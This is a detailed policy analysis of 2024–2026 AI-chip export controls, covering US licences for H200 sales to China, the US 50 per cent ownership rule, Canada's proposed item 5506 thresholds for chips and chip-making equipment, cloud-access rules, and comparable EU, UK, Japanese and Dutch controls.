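The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), published on 19 November, reports that companies had sought licenses to sell 3.4 million chips and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) gives the exact number as 879,868, across 21 applications as of 11 May 2026. The approved chips were all H200s or MI325Xs.

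The disclosure drew attention to four buyers on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies:

| Buyer | Chips sought | Chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | about 950,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 |

These approvals come to 272,000 chips, or 31 per cent of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* and questioned whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the security risks. But Business Today reports that only Tencent was on the Pentagon's list when BIS approved its licences. Tencent's chips were 17 per cent of the total. The Pentagon added the other three in February 2026, withdrew them and listed them again in June.

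The Pentagon's list is also separate from the Entity List and does not itself prohibit exports. BIS could approve a sale to Tencent without breaking its own rule, as long as it did not find that Tencent was a military end user. It is reasonable to ask whether BIS should have made that finding, but this can't be determined from the published totals.

What happened to the other 2.6 million chips is less clear. *US-Exportgenehmigungen*, from the German-language news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that BIS refused applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million chips for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. That would fit the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned sites abroad and could explain part of Alibaba's shortfall, but other reports have not confirmed the refusals.

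Some evidence also suggests that BIS staff were under pressure to approve sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pushed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Nvidia says the process took more than half a year and came with strict conditions. Both accounts could be true, since officials often push staff to work faster when a process is slow.

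### What reached China

Deliveries of H200s to China lagged far behind licences. In February 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Nvidia announced in March that it had licences and orders and was restarting production. By May about ten Chinese companies had US approval but had received no deliveries. In July Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

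Beijing caused much of the delay. Chinese officials worried about depending on American technology. They also worried about hidden vulnerabilities in chips that had passed through US territory, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Routing the chips through the US allowed Washington to collect its tariff but added to Beijing's suspicion. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported that Chinese officials had considered making companies buy a set ratio of domestic chips with each H200.

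By August, China was issuing import licences case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's US-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported in November that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and that about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong, which the EAR have treated as part of China since 2020.

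Nvidia's accounts are hard to reconcile with that stockpile. In the quarter ending in October 2026, the company's licensed sales to China of Hopper products, which include the H200, were $2.4 billion. CNA's figures imply that an eight-chip H200 server cost about $300,000 in China a year earlier, or $37,500 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost more than $22 billion. The sales figure fits the reported deliveries to Chinese companies. The stockpile may include chips that Nvidia had not yet counted as sales, or the two anonymous sources for it may have been wrong.

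On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these products to China, including those with US approval. The company has not said whether the halt is permanent, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the existing restrictions on older chips were sufficient, so exporters can still apply under the January rule.

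### The debate over sales to China

Supporters of the sales want Chinese developers to keep using American technology. AI companies write much of their code for Nvidia's software, and switching suppliers takes time and money. Chinese developers who can buy H200s have less reason to switch, which leaves Huawei with fewer customers to pay for its next chip. Kessler argued in January 2026 that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

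Chinese officials seem to have taken this argument seriously. Reuters reported concerns that H200 imports could slow China's own chip industry. Demand for Nvidia's products is also strong. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards, which comply with the export limits, at a combined list price above $35 billion.

But Beijing can decide which American chips to let in and what companies use them for. In July 2026 it reportedly planned to allow fewer than 200,000 H200s for training models, while steering companies toward Chinese processors for running models. This would let China use American chips where its own are weakest and reserve the rest of the market for domestic suppliers. China has pursued self-sufficiency in chips since at least 2014, well before the controls on AI chips, so it would probably continue even if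 Washington lifted those controls.

Supporters also say that Chinese sales pay for American research. China once provided at least a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, but Nvidia no longer depends on it. The company reported 73 per cent revenue growth in early 2026 with no data-centre sales to China. In a later quarter it earned $2.4 billion there, about 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. The argument may be stronger for AMD, which is smaller, or if other customers spend less in future.

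The main argument against the sales is the amount of computing power they would add. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. BIS approved more than four times that number of H200s and MI325Xs in a few months, though Chinese production has probably grown since Kessler's estimate. If all the approved chips were H200s, their combined TPP would be nearly 18 times the Diffusion Rule's basic limit for a country such as India.

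Prices in China's unofficial market suggest that domestic chips are still a poor substitute. CNA reported that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) by the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if Huawei could supply an equivalent in quantity. But part of the premium may reflect dependence on Nvidia's software, which supporters of exports to China want to preserve.

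Opponents also doubt that civilian buyers can keep the technology from the military. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a House hearing that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). The January rule forbids military use, but a buyer can train a model in a civilian data centre and copy the weights in minutes, and BIS would have to discover the copy to enforce the condition.

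The arguments about computing power seem stronger than those about revenue. The argument about dependence is harder to judge, because Beijing has limited imports so tightly that it is unclear what Chinese companies would do with a steady supply. Those limits are also why the approved sales have so far added much less computing power than opponents feared.

Many members of Congress want a say in these decisions. In December 2025 Representative Brian Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act, which would require the administration to notify Congress before licensing chips at least as capable as the H20 to adversaries. As with arms sales, lawmakers would have 30 days to review a proposed sale. Despite White House opposition, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

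### The 50 per cent ownership rule

Critics have also objected that the administration used security controls to bargain in trade talks. In May 2025 BIS told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China. It lifted the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnet exports to American companies. A broader rule on company ownership followed a similar course.

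The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extends the Entity List's restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned by one or more listed parties. It also covers companies owned by parties on the US military end-user list and by some parties under US sanctions.

Exporters have to add together the stakes that listed companies hold in a business. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of two listed companies whose stakes of 30 and 20 per cent in another company together reach the 50 per cent threshold. The rule also applies through chains of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a holding company that owns half of a Canadian chip designer, the rule covers the designer even though the listed company's economic share is only 25 per cent.

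When a subsidiary's listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply to it, even if they come from the owner with the smallest stake. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* adds that the foreign direct product rule applies to the subsidiary if it applies to any of those owners. A company partly owned by Huawei could therefore lose access to chips made abroad with US equipment. If an exporter knows a listed party owns part of a customer but not how much, the exporter must find out or apply for a licence.

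The rule depends on ownership, not control. A listed company that held 49 per cent of another firm's shares and most of its board seats would not trigger it. The rule would also not have covered Honor, the phone business that Huawei sold to a Chinese consortium in November 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service, Honor stayed off the Entity List and resumed work with American suppliers, even though Huawei had reportedly transferred research teams and technology to it.

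After Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of October 2025, the United States suspended the rule for a year from 10 November. In return, China suspended its new restrictions on rare earth exports. In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce by two months, and BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that BIS did not change the rule and that the requirements will return unless BIS acts again.

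Lawyers are advising companies to trace their customers' owners now. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), the duty to investigate unclear ownership applies even during the suspension. That is doubtful, because the suspension also covers the part of the EAR that contains this duty. For now, an unlisted company half-owned by a listed one can buy many ordinary chips without a licence. It would need a licence to buy an H200, regardless of the suspension, if it or its parent were in China.

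## Canada's controls on semiconductors, 2024 to 2026

Canada's Export Control List (ECL) had no entry for AI chips while the US government was deciding how many H200s China could buy. The list did include item 5506, which cabinet created in July 2024 for strategic technology that the multilateral regimes did not control. Cabinet expanded the item in April 2025, and in April 2026 the Canadian government proposed adding AI chips and lithography and deposition machines to it.

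That proposal had apparently not become law by late 2026. Ottawa publishes proposed regulations in Part I of the Canada Gazette and final ones in Part II. The order would take effect 30 days after it appeared in Part II. The public had until 25 May to comment, according to Baker McKenzie. On 21 June the Government of Canada's official copy of the list still gave April 2025 as the date of its last amendment. Osler's *Legislative Update Report No. 2026-20 Le Bulletin D’actualités Législatives* (2026), a law firm's record of new legislation, lists no such order in the Part II issue of 21 October. Three earlier reports in the series, all from Mondaq, list none either: *Legislative Update Report No. 2026-13* (2026) for the issue of 1 July, *No. 2026-17* (2026) for those of 26 August and 9 September, and *No. 2026-18* (2026) for that of 23 September.

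These reports do not cover every issue, so a final order could have appeared in, for example, mid-July, early October or November. On this evidence, though, Canada had still not listed AI chips by performance. Group 1 of the ECL controls some fast computers, but the control is based on their speed at the 64-bit arithmetic used in scientific computing, and AI chips mostly handle shorter numbers. The 2025 additions took about four months from proposal to entry into force. At the same pace, the 2026 order would have taken effect in late August.

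### July 2024: quantum computers and the first chip controls

Canada's 2024 order, SOR/2024-112, applies item 5506 to all destinations except the United States, as Group 1 does for most dual-use goods.

The order covered quantum computers, which use the physics of very small particles to do certain calculations much faster than ordinary machines. When the government proposed the next set of controls in December 2024, it warned in the Canada Gazette that a capable enough quantum computer might break the tools that protect national secrets and personal data. Canadian companies, including Xanadu in Toronto, build these machines, so the control affected a domestic industry from the start.

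Cryogenic chips are ordinary silicon circuits redesigned to work close to absolute zero. Many quantum processors must operate at such temperatures. A cryogenic chip can sit next to the processor and control it, which avoids running thousands of cables to room-temperature electronics.

The order also covered technology for gate-all-around transistors, meaning the knowledge needed to develop and make them. A transistor's gate switches the current on and off. Wrapping it around all sides of the channel that carries the current reduces leakage, so factories can make the transistor smaller. The Wassenaar lists already included software for designing these transistors. Canada's control does not require a permit for a phone just because it contains them.

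Scanning electron microscopes sweep a beam of electrons over a surface and show details far too small for visible light. Item 5506 covers those designed to photograph chips, including models that recover a chip's design by imaging it layer by layer. The April 2026 proposal in the Canada Gazette restates the conditions, and a microscope has to meet all of them:

- it positions the sample to within 30 nanometres and uses lasers to measure that position;
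- it can store images of more than 200 million pixels;
- neighbouring images overlap by less than 5 per cent, and the software joins them to within 50 nanometres;
- its electron beam runs at more than 21 kilovolts.

A laboratory can combine thousands of pictures from such a microscope into a single map of a chip's circuits. The entry excludes microscopes that accept the standard wafer carriers used in chip factories, so it mainly targets reverse engineering rather than quality control. Canada has an unusual interest in reverse engineering because TechInsights, an Ottawa company, takes chips apart to find out how they work and who made them.

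### April 2025: etching machines and masks

The second order, SOR/2025-89, took effect on 25 April 2025. Its additions dealt more directly with chip factories.

Etching machines remove material from a wafer to leave a pattern. Item 5506 covers two types. The first etches in every direction and removes silicon-germanium at least 100 times faster than silicon. Chipmakers need that selectivity to make gate-all-around transistors. They stack alternating layers of the two materials and then etch away the silicon-germanium, which leaves thin sheets of silicon for the gate to surround. The second type etches straight down, and the item covers it if it has a pulsed power source, gas valves that switch in less than 300 milliseconds, and a wafer holder with at least 20 separately controlled temperature zones.

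*Amendments To Canada's Export Control List* (2024), by the law firm Bennett Jones, includes etching equipment among the 2024 controls instead. The December 2024 proposal gave equipment for making advanced chips as one of its reasons, which fits the later date better. Either way, etching equipment was on the list by the end of April 2025.

The item also covers masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography and their pellicles, the thin membranes that keep dust off the masks. A mask carries the pattern that the lithography machine projects onto the wafer, and each layer of a chip needs its own. Controls on masks and pellicles can restrict a factory that already has the machine, because it needs new masks for every new chip design.

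Another entry covers machines that test whole wafers at 4.5 kelvin (−268.65°C) or below. Cryogenic chip makers use them to find faulty circuits before packaging. Outside semiconductors, Mondaq's *Export compliance for Canadian aerospace defence* describes new controls on metal 3D printers that correct themselves as they work and on coating technology for jet engines and missiles.

McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada implements new export controls reflecting increasing use of unilateral measures* (2025) describes the changes as a notable shift in Canadian policy. They were legally unilateral because no export control regime had agreed to them, but Canada was acting with other countries. Officials negotiated the 2026 proposal with allies and expected as many as 40 countries to adopt consistent controls.

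### April 2026: lithography and deposition

The third step would move item 5506 much further into the equipment of an advanced chip factory. The proposed entry for lithography machines covers those that use light of 193 nanometres or longer, can print features of 45 nanometres or smaller, and align each layer with the one below to within 1.5 nanometres. The exporter calculates the smallest feature as follows:

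smallest feature = wavelength × 0.25 ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. An immersion machine puts water between the lens and the wafer, raising the aperture to about 1.35. With 193-nanometre light, the result is 193 × 0.25 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. A machine without water has an aperture of about 0.93 and a result of about 52 nanometres, so the entry does not cover it.

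The Wassenaar entry for lithography uses the same formula with a multiplier of 0.35, which gives about 50 nanometres for the immersion machine and leaves it uncontrolled. Canada's multiplier is lower because factories can print smaller features than the Wassenaar formula implies. The Canadian entry would still not cover older immersion machines that align layers less accurately than it specifies.

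Epitaxy machines grow a thin crystal layer on a wafer. The proposal covers machines that grow silicon or silicon-germanium below 685°C and have a separate chamber for cleaning the wafer's surface first. These machines can make the alternating layers for gate-all-around transistors, so the proposal would control both this step and the etching step that follows.

Deposition machines add thin films of other materials. Most of the proposed entries concern the metal contacts and wires that connect transistors. These are difficult to make because the channels that hold the metal may be only tens of atoms wide in places. One entry covers machines that fill channels narrower than 40 nanometres with tungsten. Others cover machines that deposit cobalt or ruthenium, or that move a wafer between several chambers without exposing it to air.

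Many of these entries depend on temperatures, pressures and the order of the steps. One ruthenium entry, for example, applies to machines that keep the wafer between 20°C and 500°C and use a particular kind of chemical source. An exporter could rarely classify such a machine from a brochure and would probably need help from its designers.

### The threshold for AI chips

The proposal would require a permit for any chip with a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more under the US formula, which multiplies speed by bit length. The example in the proposed text is a chip that performs 750 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

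750 × 8 = 6,000

A chip would also reach the threshold by performing 375 trillion 16-bit operations or 1,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second. The proposal adopts the US rules on sparsity and on chips that support several number formats.

The US threshold is 4,800, or lower for chips with high performance relative to their area. The next table compares the two, using the manufacturer's specifications.

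| Nvidia chip | Main use | TPP | US classification under the 2023 thresholds | Canadian proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Data centres in China | 2,368 | Neither paragraph | Not covered |
| A100 | Data centres | 4,992 | 3A090.a | Not covered |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | about 5,280 | 3A090.a | Not covered |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | about 6,700 | 3A090.a | Covered |
| H100 | Data centres | 15,832 | 3A090.a | Covered |

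Exporters could ship an A100 or an RTX 4090 from Canada without a permit under this entry, but the RTX 4090's successor, the RTX 5090, exceeds the TPP threshold. Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity. Halving that figure to remove the effect of sparsity, then multiplying by four for the bit length, gives a TPP of about 6,700.

The proposed entry has no exclusion for gaming products and no equivalent of the US notification procedure. A Vancouver shop that shipped a gaming computer with an RTX 5090 to a customer in London would need an individual permit, because no general export permit covers item 5506. US rules would not normally require a licence for the same sale. Global Affairs Canada describes the category as targeting only the most advanced microprocessors, so it probably did not intend to cover such sales. A general permit for friendly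 countries or an exclusion for consumer products would remove the need for an individual permit.

The proposal also has no performance-density test. If a designer divided an H100 into three equal chips and sold them separately, each would have a TPP of about 5,277 and would not need a Canadian permit. The US density test would still cover chips as small as a ninth of an H100.

The proposal has a similar gap for computers. It covers any computer or electronic assembly that contains at least one chip above the threshold, but it does not add up the performance of chips below the threshold. It would not cover a server with eight A100s, even though their combined TPP is nearly 40,000, about two and a half times that of a single H100.

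Canada has reasons to accept these gaps. A density test requires the die area, which an exporter who did not make the chip may not know. The test also matters most where designers are adjusting products to fit the rules, and the leading designers must already satisfy the stricter US test. An A100 in Toronto remains subject to US law wherever its owner sends it. The Canadian proposal would therefore give Canada its own control over the most powerful chips but leave it dependent on US controls for the rest.

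The proposal treats friendly destinations more strictly than US law does. A Toronto company would need a Canadian permit, but normally no US licence, to sell H100s to a British university. It would need both to sell them to a university in Shanghai.

### Boards with programmable chips

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the buyer can rearrange after manufacture. Engineers use FPGAs in radar, communications and prototypes of new processors, where the design may change or the volume is too small to justify a custom chip. The proposal covers boards, modules and other equipment that contain large FPGAs. Other entries in Group 1 already cover some individual FPGAs, and boards that resist radiation or have encryption functions.

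FPGAs do their work with small lookup tables, each of which stores the output for every combination of inputs. The exporter adds up the inputs of all the tables on the board and needs a permit if the total is at least 1.8 million. The proposed text gives the example of a board with two FPGAs, each with 150,000 six-input tables:

2 × 150,000 × 6 = 1,800,000

Unlike the AI chip entry, this entry applies to the board as a whole, so a manufacturer could not avoid it by replacing one large FPGA with several small ones.

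### How many exporters the order would affect

Global Affairs Canada consulted more than 15 organisations in industry and academia, working in semiconductors, aerospace and defence, advanced manufacturing and AI research. The department believes they included most of those the order would affect. It concluded that the order was unlikely to have a large effect because Canadian companies make few or none of the items it covers.

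The department expects 15 additional permit applications in the first year and 22 a year by the tenth, from up to 14 companies. It processed an average of 5,693 applications a year for military and strategic goods between 2014 and 2024, so 22 more would be an increase of 0.4 per cent. Relative to the 107 applications for strategic goods under Group 5 in 2025, the increase would be 14 per cent in the first year and about 21 per cent by the tenth.

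The department estimates that applications will cost exporters only $416 a year in total, assuming 22 applications that each take half an hour and $18.91 in wages. It acknowledges that some exporters would also have to wait for a decision or might lose a sale if officials refused, which typically happens in less than 1 per cent of cases. Half an hour seems too little to establish whether a deposition machine falls under an entry that depends on its chamber pressure, though it may be enough to fill in the form.

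The government's analysis is least convincing where it groups advanced processors with items "not currently produced, manufactured, or used in Canada". Canadian universities and cloud companies already use H100s, which are well above the proposed threshold. These organizations seldom export processors, but they may sell old equipment or send faulty servers abroad for repair. They would need a permit to send a server to Taiwan for repair, but not to Texas.

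The proposed order could affect chip design work more than finished chips. It covers technology for developing or producing AI chips, and Canada has engineers who do this work. AMD has a large design office in Markham, Ontario, and Tenstorrent, which designs AI processors, began in Toronto. A team in Ontario would need a permit to send the design of a sufficiently powerful chip to a foundry in Taiwan, because the design would be listed technology. One permit can cover repeated transfers to the same recipient, which may be why the department expects so few applications.

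Canada's industrial plans could also increase the number. *Canada looks to strengthen its computer chip supply chain* (Sandle, 2026) describes a strategy built on critical minerals, photonics (chips that use light to carry data) and advanced packaging. Packaging plants join finished dies and memory into a working product. If a Canadian plant did this for AI processors, Canada would export large numbers of controlled chips even though foundries elsewhere had made the silicon. For now, the department's forecast seems reasonable for factory equipment, but it could be much too low for gaming computers. It also assumes that Canada will not become a significant producer.

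Exporters apply through an online system called New Export Controls On-Line (NEXCOL), and their applications identify buyers and describe the goods in detail. Sky News Arabia's *كندا تحقق في اختراق حكومي يُشتبه بدور للذكاء الاصطناعي فيه* reports that the department discovered a breach of the system on 25 November 2026, suspended the service, and restored it on 28 November. Officials suspected the attackers of using AI tools but did not say whether the attackers had seen or stolen any data. A more precise control list requires exporters to submit more technical detail, which makes the system a more attractive target.

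### Transit through Canada and access to allied suppliers

The main practical reasons the government gave for the 2026 order were to prevent evasion through Canada and to keep allied countries willing to sell Canada advanced technology.

Reselling imported chips illustrates the concern about evasion. Suppose a dealer in Vancouver buys 200 H100s made in Taiwan and sells them to a company in Kuala Lumpur that plans to send them on to China. Item 5400 probably does not apply because the chips are not of US origin. If no Group 1 entry applies either, the dealer needs no Canadian permit, and Canadian customs officers would have no grounds to stop the shipment for lacking one. The sale may break US law, but American officials do not inspect cargo leaving Vancouver for Malaysia.

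With H100s on the ECL, the dealer would have to name the Malaysian buyer in a permit application, and officials could ask how the buyer would use the chips. Customs officers could detain the shipment if the dealer had no permit. The permit requirement would not stop a dealer who lied about the buyer, but it would give Canadian authorities a chance to examine the sale and an offence to prosecute.

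The order would do less to control cargo that only changes ships in Canada. Because item 5401 exempts many foreign goods in transit, a smuggler in a third country with the right shipping papers could route chips through a Canadian port without a permit. The government's analysis gives no example of AI chips diverted through Canada, so the size of the problem is unknown.

The concern about suppliers came partly from the companies and researchers that the department consulted, some of whom warned that US firms might face limits on exports to Canada if Canada did not adopt consistent controls. Canada's semiconductor industry produced $28.8 billion of output in 2020 and relied on $7.3 billion of imports. Losing access to foreign equipment would cost the industry far more than filing 22 permit applications a year.

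The United States had not imposed such limits on AI chips for Canadian buyers. Both the 2023 rule and the AI Diffusion Rule treated Canada favourably, although Canada had no comparable control on AI chips. But Canada's exemption from the US equipment rule of December 2024 depended partly on its own power to control exports of important machines, so the Canadian government had a reason to keep its controls up to date.

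The case for the controls therefore rests on an existing gap in the law that could allow diversion, and on a risk of losing access to suppliers that had not materialised. The low expected cost makes both arguments easier to accept. If the final entry also covered ordinary gaming computers, Ottawa would have to narrow it or find better evidence of diversion to justify the extra work.

### Wider purposes for the export control list

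The 2026 proposal relies on the long-standing power in the Export and Import Permits Act (EIPA) to control strategic goods for security reasons. A recent budget act gives cabinet two more purposes. Under Justice Canada's *Budget 2025 Implementation Act, No. 1* (2026), which received royal assent on 26 March 2026, cabinet could also list an article to:

- ensure that its supply and distribution, in Canada or internationally, are consistent with Canada's economic security interests; or
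- respond to the acts, policies or practices of a foreign country.

Foreign Minister Anita Anand told a House of Commons committee that global disruptions move quickly and that the changes would help protect the economy from supply chain shocks, according to a Government of Canada transcript.

Unlike the existing security purpose, the economic security purpose would let cabinet keep goods in Canada because the country needs them, or send them to particular partners. For example, cabinet could restrict exports of a mineral used to make chips during a shortage, even if no buyer had military ties. In a trade dispute, cabinet could use the power to respond to foreign acts.

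The Government of Canada's copy of the EIPA listed both purposes as not in force on 17 June 2026. Courthouse Libraries BC's *Budget 2025 Implementation Act, No. 1* (2026) records orders bringing other parts of the act into force, but none for the EIPA changes as of July. The next budget bill is C-43, Parliament of Canada's *Budget 2026 Implementation Act, No. 1*. None of the first 27 divisions in its part on miscellaneous measures is about the EIPA. The government does not need the wider purposes to control AI chips, since it already considers the chips militarily useful. The purposes would matter more for older chips and raw materials whose importance is mainly economic.

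### Cloud storage and rented computing power

Item 5506 covers technology as well as goods, so Global Affairs Canada's cloud guidance, Notice to Exporters No. 1159, applies to it. McCarthy Tétrault's *Navigating Export Controls In The Clouds* (2026) explains that the test is whether someone outside Canada has a reasonable possibility of examining the content.

Suppose an Ottawa company has instructions for making gate-all-around transistors. Under that test, the outcome would depend on who can open the file:

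| Server | Who can open the file | Transfer out of Canada? |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal | Staff in Canada only | No |
| Ireland | Staff in Canada only, because the server's owner cannot decrypt it | Probably not |
| Ireland | Staff in Canada and the server's owner in Ireland | Probably |
| Montreal | Staff in Canada and a colleague in Ireland with a password | Yes |

The company may need a permit for the colleague in Ireland even if that person never opens the file, because the test concerns whether they could. Storing the file on a foreign server can make access more likely, but the department does not treat the server's location as enough by itself. Item 5506 would not apply to a colleague in Boston, because it excludes the United States.

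This approach suits companies that use encryption and control their passwords carefully. It is harder for a university that shares a research drive with partners in several countries, because adding one person to the drive could count as transferring everything on it. The university would have to separate controlled technology from basic research and public information, which need no permit.

When a company in Shenzhen rents computing power from H100s in a Toronto data centre, the chips stay in Canada, so nobody exports them. The customer sends data and instructions and receives results, such as a trained AI model or a weather forecast. The customer cannot normally learn from these results how to develop or produce an H100, so the data centre has disclosed no technology for a listed chip.

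Mondaq's *Export Controls On Software, Transfers In The Cloud, And Artificial Intelligence* notes that Global Affairs Canada's handbook lists "cloud access" as an example of an intangible export, alongside downloads and e-mail. The example refers to access to controlled software or technology, so not every use of a computer in Canada is an export of that computer. A data centre would still need a permit to give a customer controlled software or confidential technical data about the machine. The 2026 proposal would cover technology specially designed for using AI computers, so a provider would have to be careful about what support it offered, though it could still share public manuals.

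It is harder to say whether a foreign customer needs a permit to download its own files from Canada. If a Korean chip company stored its gate-all-around designs in Toronto and later downloaded them in Seoul, the designs would move from Canada to another country. That seems to fit the wording of the EIPA, which covers disclosing technology "in any manner" from Canada. But the customer would learn nothing new, so it is doubtful that Parliament meant to require a permit.

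Adding AI chips to item 5506 would not change how rented computing power is treated. Under the EIPA, a Chinese company that could not get a permit to import H100s from Canada could still rent the same chips in Toronto, unless sanctions applied to it. The United States took a different approach in November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a licence requirement for chips going to data centres anywhere in the world that give Chinese-owned companies access to large amounts of computing power.

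## Comparison with the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and the Netherlands

Canada's proposed threshold for AI chips, a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 6,000, is already law in the European Union and the United Kingdom. The texts are alike because allied officials negotiated common controls, which each government then adopted. The Canada Gazette forecasts consistent controls in as many as 40 countries. Reaching 40 would require about nine countries in addition to the 27 EU members, the United Kingdom, Japan, the United States and Canada. These governments agree much less on how far controls should reach beyond their own territory and which sales to refuse.

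### How the shared lists began

After the US controls of October 2022, advanced Chinese chip factories could still buy machines from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. In January 2023, American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached a first agreement, which covered these sales. They never published it, but Japan and the Netherlands announced new controls within months.

A larger group then worked on quantum computers, chip technology and metal 3D printing. Each government put the agreed items on its own national list. Spain and France did so first, followed in 2024 by the United Kingdom in April, Canada in July and the United States in September. The US and EU entries are numbered alike, with technology for gate-all-around transistors listed as 3E905 in the US and 3E505 in the EU, and quantum computers as 4A906 and 4A506.

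National lists avoid the Russian veto, but each government has to legislate separately, so the versions can differ for months or years.

### Japan and the Netherlands

Japan added 23 types of chip-making equipment to its control list on 23 July 2023. Eleven deposit thin films, four are for lithography, and the rest etch, clean, heat or inspect wafers. Exporters need a licence for every destination, but for 42 countries and regions they can get one licence that covers many shipments. China is not among them, so Japanese companies need individual licences to sell the equipment there. The government did not name China as the target.

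The 2023 list set no threshold for AI chips. It is unclear whether Japan has added one since.

The Netherlands began requiring licences for more of ASML's machines on 1 September 2023. It already controlled extreme ultraviolet machines under the Wassenaar Arrangement and had not let ASML ship one to China. The new rule covered immersion machines that print features of 45 nanometres or smaller and align layers to within 1.5 nanometres, the same limits Canada proposed in 2026. It also covered some deposition equipment.

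In September 2024 the Dutch government extended the rule to two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The US zero de minimis limit then stopped covering them, so ASML had to apply for export licences from the Dutch government instead of the US government. The Dutch government added some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

The Netherlands has no separate threshold for AI chips because the EU list applies there directly.

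### The European Union

Annex I of the EU's dual-use regulation lists the goods that need a licence to leave the Union. Member states can also keep national lists, which normally apply to all destinations outside the EU. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that other members can require licences for items on one member state's list. If they do not, a company could need a licence to export a machine from one member state but not from its neighbour.

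The European Commission (2025) wanted the same controls to start in all 27 member states at once. The regulation allows it to update Annex I to reflect commitments that members have accepted in the multilateral regimes, but Russia's conduct had made agreement in those regimes difficult. According to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (European Commission, 2025), the member states told the Commission on 23 May 2025 that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". Because Wassenaar's EU members had promised to control the items, the Commission could add them to Annex I even though Wassenaar as a whole had not adopted them.

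The European Commission adopted the new control list on 8 September 2025, and it took effect on 15 November. In April 2026, the Canadian government's analysis still referred to the EU controls as a draft.

Entry 3A501.a.16 covers chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more, and 4A507 covers computers that contain them. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) also lists new entries for lithography, etching, deposition and epitaxy equipment, masks, and scanning electron microscopes. Most of these entries match item 5506 or its proposed additions.

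The EU chip entry appears to contain a drafting error. Its notes give 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second as an example of a chip that reaches a TPP of 6,000, but 300 × 16 is 4,800, the US threshold. The drafters probably adapted the US text and failed to update this example. The discrepancy matters for Nvidia's A100, whose TPP of 4,992 is too low for the entry under the formula but high enough going by the example. An exporter could reasonably follow the formula but would be wise to ask the licensing authority first. The Canadian proposal omits the 16-bit example.

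A further EU update took effect on 20 November 2026. According to *Check your material master*, a guide from the trade software company AEB, it added equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, for extreme ultraviolet lithography and for cleaning single wafers. It also expanded the entries for integrated circuits, although the guide does not mention a change to the 6,000 threshold. If Canada adopted its April proposal unchanged, it would therefore be behind the EU on some equipment.

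### The United Kingdom

The UK's *Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* set a TPP threshold of 6,000 from 1 April 2024, more than a year before the EU. The control applied only to chips that also had data links of at least 600 gigabytes per second, a condition BIS had dropped in 2023. Nvidia's H800 falls below that speed, so a British company could have exported one to China without a UK licence for the chip, though it would still have needed a US licence.

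The UK rule also kept the older US method of counting the longest input or output of an operation, so some chips could score twice as high as under the 2023 US formula.

In December 2025 the UK replaced these entries with ones numbered like the EU's, including 3A501.a.16 for chips, and added lithography, epitaxy and deposition equipment. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/30* (2025) explains that the government wanted the same rules in Great Britain as in Northern Ireland, where EU controls apply directly. The new EU list took effect there on 15 November, a month before the British one.

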